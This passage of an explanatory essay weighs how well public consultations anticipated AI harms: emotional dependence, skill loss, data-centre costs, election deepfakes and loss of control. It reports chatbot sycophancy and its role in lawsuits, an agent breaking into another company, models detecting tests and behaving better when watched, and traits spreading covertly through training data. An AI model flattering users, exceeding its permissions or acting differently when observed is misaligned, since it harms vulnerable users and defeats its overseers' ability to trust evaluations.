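The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it joined MIT researchers to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. Yet OpenAI had taken part in the 2023 assembly, whose organisers, the Collective Intelligence Project, had recommended long-term studies of how such models affect their users. In the research with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more.

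In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations showing heightened emotional attachment, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. An assembly of 100 randomly chosen users would have had about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

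Courts are now considering whether OpenAI is to blame for some of the damage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the case was heading for a jury. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight more followed on 14 October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* lists dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm and "unhealthy emotional dependence" among their allegations.

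These allegations are unproven. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states also say that the harms were foreseeable. If they are right, the risk was neglected, at least by OpenAI.

Users may be bad at reporting sycophancy because they enjoy it. In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made participants more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make peace. Participants still trusted the flattering model more.

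#### Are people losing skills?

Some evidence supports the 2023 participants' worry about thinking for themselves, although the studies are mostly small or short. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics started using it for other patients. The share in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also explain part of the fall.

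A randomised experiment in Turkey gives stronger evidence about learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some secondary-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. These students did much better during practice, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without the chatbot than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the tool's design, which a general warning about over-reliance doesn't cover.

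The 2023 assembly was right to worry about over-reliance, though its participants were not the first to think of it. The public's concern about emotional dependence came too late to count as much of a prediction. By 2025, most participants in the Global Dialogues feared that children would become dependent on AI, but the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had already been in the news.

### The costs of data centres

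Experts also warned about the environment early, though not always accurately. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated that one unusually compute-intensive way of developing a language model could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars in their lifetimes. Google researchers later calculated that the figure was about 88 times too high for that model. The general warning about emissions proved more accurate, because companies went on to build far larger models and many more data centres.

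By 2022, a widely used taxonomy from DeepMind included a category for environmental damage. Among the risks that Rao and colleagues examined, environmental harm made up 3% of those from researchers but at most 0.3% of those in developers' model cards. Lay people also seldom mentioned it when they were asked about harms for *Particip-AI* in 2024.

Chatbot users can't see how much electricity their questions consume, and surveys built around conversations have the same limitation. Li and colleagues left "resource demands" out of their scenarios because this failure doesn't usually appear in a single exchange with a chatbot, so their participants could have described every scenario perfectly without mentioning electricity.

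People who live near data centres see more of the centres' effects. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper. They gave up in 2022, and the records showed that the company's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the lack of public oversight. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the present opposition to data centres back to that dispute.

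Data centres featured in 41 local ballot measures in ten US states on 3 November 2026. Voters favoured some form of restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | To ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | To ban data centres outright |
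| Seven communities in Illinois | To support a moratorium or restrictions, or to reject questions favouring data centres |
| One community in Wisconsin | To require voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | To reject extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres |

Voters worried about data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds the cost of electricity and local control over development. These concerns are more specific than experts' early estimates of the carbon emissions from training a model, which would not show that a cooling system keeps neighbours awake.

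The results are weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. 77% of voters opposed data centres, but more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, as Mahoney reports, and people collect signatures where opposition is already strong. A poll of Ohioans the month before provides a partial check because it included people in places with no measure to vote on. In that poll, 71% supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

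Evidence supported the voters' concern about electricity prices. Ohio and Illinois both get at least some of their power through PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States. PJM holds auctions that pay power companies to guarantee future supply. In the auction for 2025–2026, the price for most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to current and expected data centres. Changes to the auction's rules and the closure of old power stations also contributed.

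Water and noise problems from data centres vary much more from place to place, so a harm in one town doesn't show that another town's fears were justified. Data centres also bring jobs and tax revenue, so a vote against one is partly a judgment about values.

The concern about energy use proved right, but it hardly supports the idea that randomly chosen people notice what experts miss. Researchers wrote about it first, most survey participants ignored it, and the details came from residents with direct experience. The Belgian panel did raise the subject in 2024, more than two years before the American votes.

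### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Some public fears have proved less accurate. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. The Belgian panel asked for stricter rules on deepfakes that spring. In a Pew survey late that summer, 57% of US adults were extremely or very concerned that people trying to influence the presidential election would use AI to create false information. This fear is specific enough to check against what happened in the elections.

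Experts shared the concern about false information. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 that a well-timed forgery could tip an election. In a January 2024 World Economic Forum survey, about 1,500 specialists ranked false information, including AI-generated false information, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

People did try to influence elections with forgeries. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Rao and colleagues mention a fake video in which a US congressman appeared to promise military support for Taiwan's governing party before its election. But researchers found no clear evidence that forgeries changed a national result that year. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research organisation, identified only 27 AI-generated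 items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The evidence can't rule out a small effect. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not detect a forgery that shifted the vote by half a point, enough to decide a very close election. The warnings may also have helped prevent the harm. Less than a month after the New Hampshire calls, US regulators declared that existing law banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls. But the large effect that many people feared did not appear, so for 2024 this was a false alarm that both the public and experts raised.

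Deepfakes did more recorded harm outside elections. Among the incidents that Rao and colleagues analysed, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation were about twice as common as disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence. Concern about impersonation, which ranked highest among Americans in Pew's comparison of the public with experts, matched the recorded harm much better than the fear about elections did.

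#### Losing control of AI

The public's greater fear of AI escaping human control is harder to judge. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of the incidents in the same database, which ran to January 2025, and Li and colleagues described "rogue AI" as a concern that nobody had yet observed. Milder forms of it have been observed since. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company, Fortune reports, and the states suing OpenAI cite rogue agents in their complaints.

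A break-in by one agent is far less serious than the extinction that some survey participants had in mind, but it is a reason to take the fear of AI escaping control more seriously. Surveys usually asked whether this would happen within ten or twenty years, so it is too early to call the fear a false alarm. If participants had predicted a specific event, such as an agent breaking into a company without its developer's permission before 2027, they would clearly have been right.

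### Risks that only expert testing found

Some important risks don't seem to appear in the published results of any public process on AI. One is that models can recognise when someone is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. A score of 0.5 meant guessing, and 1 meant the model always rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, not far behind the human comparison group's 0.92.

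This matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks developers are watching. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found evidence that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were in a test. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. The same problem could affect the over-reliance tests that the Collective Intelligence Project recommended and most other ways to check the risks on the public's list.

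Another example, from July 2025, surprised many researchers. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate strings of numbers. They removed any numbers with obvious associations and trained a second model on the rest. The second model's preference for owls rose from about 12% to about 60%, although there were no references to animals in the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. A dangerous tendency could spread in the same way, and a person reading the training data would see nothing wrong.

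Lay people had almost no chance of finding either risk, because a chatbot user sees one conversation at a time and can't compare how the model behaves in a thousand tests with how it behaves elsewhere. The two risks count as public misses in the two-by-two table only if the harm occurs outside the laboratory, but they already fit the prediction that lay people will overlook hidden causes.

### Was the public early?

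The table gives the main dates for each concern.

| Concern | Experts wrote about it | A public process raised it | Harm documented | Someone acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and loss of skills | 1983, 2021 | 2023 | 2025, in studies | 2023: OpenAI agreed that the risk needed better tests |
| Emotional dependence | 1976, 2021 | 2023, but ranked near the bottom | From 2023, in press reports and then lawsuits | 2025: OpenAI changed ChatGPT; 2026: states sued |
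| Data centres' use of energy and water | 2019 | 2024 | 2022, in The Dalles | 2026: local votes |
| Deepfakes in elections | 2018 | 2024 | Attempts, but no clear effect on a national result | 2024: US regulators acted on automated calls |

Experts raised every concern before the public processes did, but the comparison favours them. Thousands of specialists have written about computers since the 1960s, and picking out Weizenbaum in hindsight is like quoting the one warning that happened to be right from a list of 200. The taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 are a fairer baseline because they were meant to list the main risks of language models. They still came before the public processes on every concern except election deepfakes, where the 2018 expert warning came first.

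The public was better at judging which known risks mattered most than at finding new ones. The 2023 participants rightly ranked over-reliance at the top when developers hardly mentioned it, and American voters treated the local costs of data centres as urgent. But the public gave too little weight to emotional attachment and, judging by events so far, too much to election deepfakes.

### Did the public's concerns change anything?

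A decision can come after a public process without being influenced by it. Ideally, evidence of influence would show that the people in charge named the process as a reason and that their decision differed from what they had already planned.

OpenAI's response to emotional dependence doesn't meet that standard. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the company said in October 2025 that it would include emotional dependence in its models' safety tests, two years after the assembly's organisers had called for tests of over-reliance. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping to improve ChatGPT's behaviour. The sycophancy failure and the Raine family's lawsuit had also given the company strong reasons to act, so the assembly probably had little influence on the decision.

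The assembly's advice that companies look for harms after releasing a model deserved more attention than it got. Two statements of this advice ranked 22nd and 33rd of the 136, and the Collective Intelligence Project observed that most companies had published no plans to follow it. The sycophantic update of 2025 caused the kind of problem that such monitoring is meant to catch, so participants were right about the remedy even though they had not named the danger.

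OpenAI's 2025 changes to its Model Spec are better evidence of influence, because the company attributed them to public input. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of input. However, the best-documented change of 2025 concerned political content, not a newly discovered risk.

Governments can go much further when they want to. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018. In AI policy, the closest parallel is Taiwan's anti-fraud law of 2024, although the ministry was looking for ways to stop the scams before it held the assembly.

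The American votes on data centres had the most direct effect, because many of them changed local rules. In the Wisconsin community, voters will also decide on each future project that costs more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois questions and the one in New Jersey were only advisory. None of the measures required voters to hear witnesses or discuss the evidence together, so their success is better evidence of the power of a ballot than of the power of deliberation.
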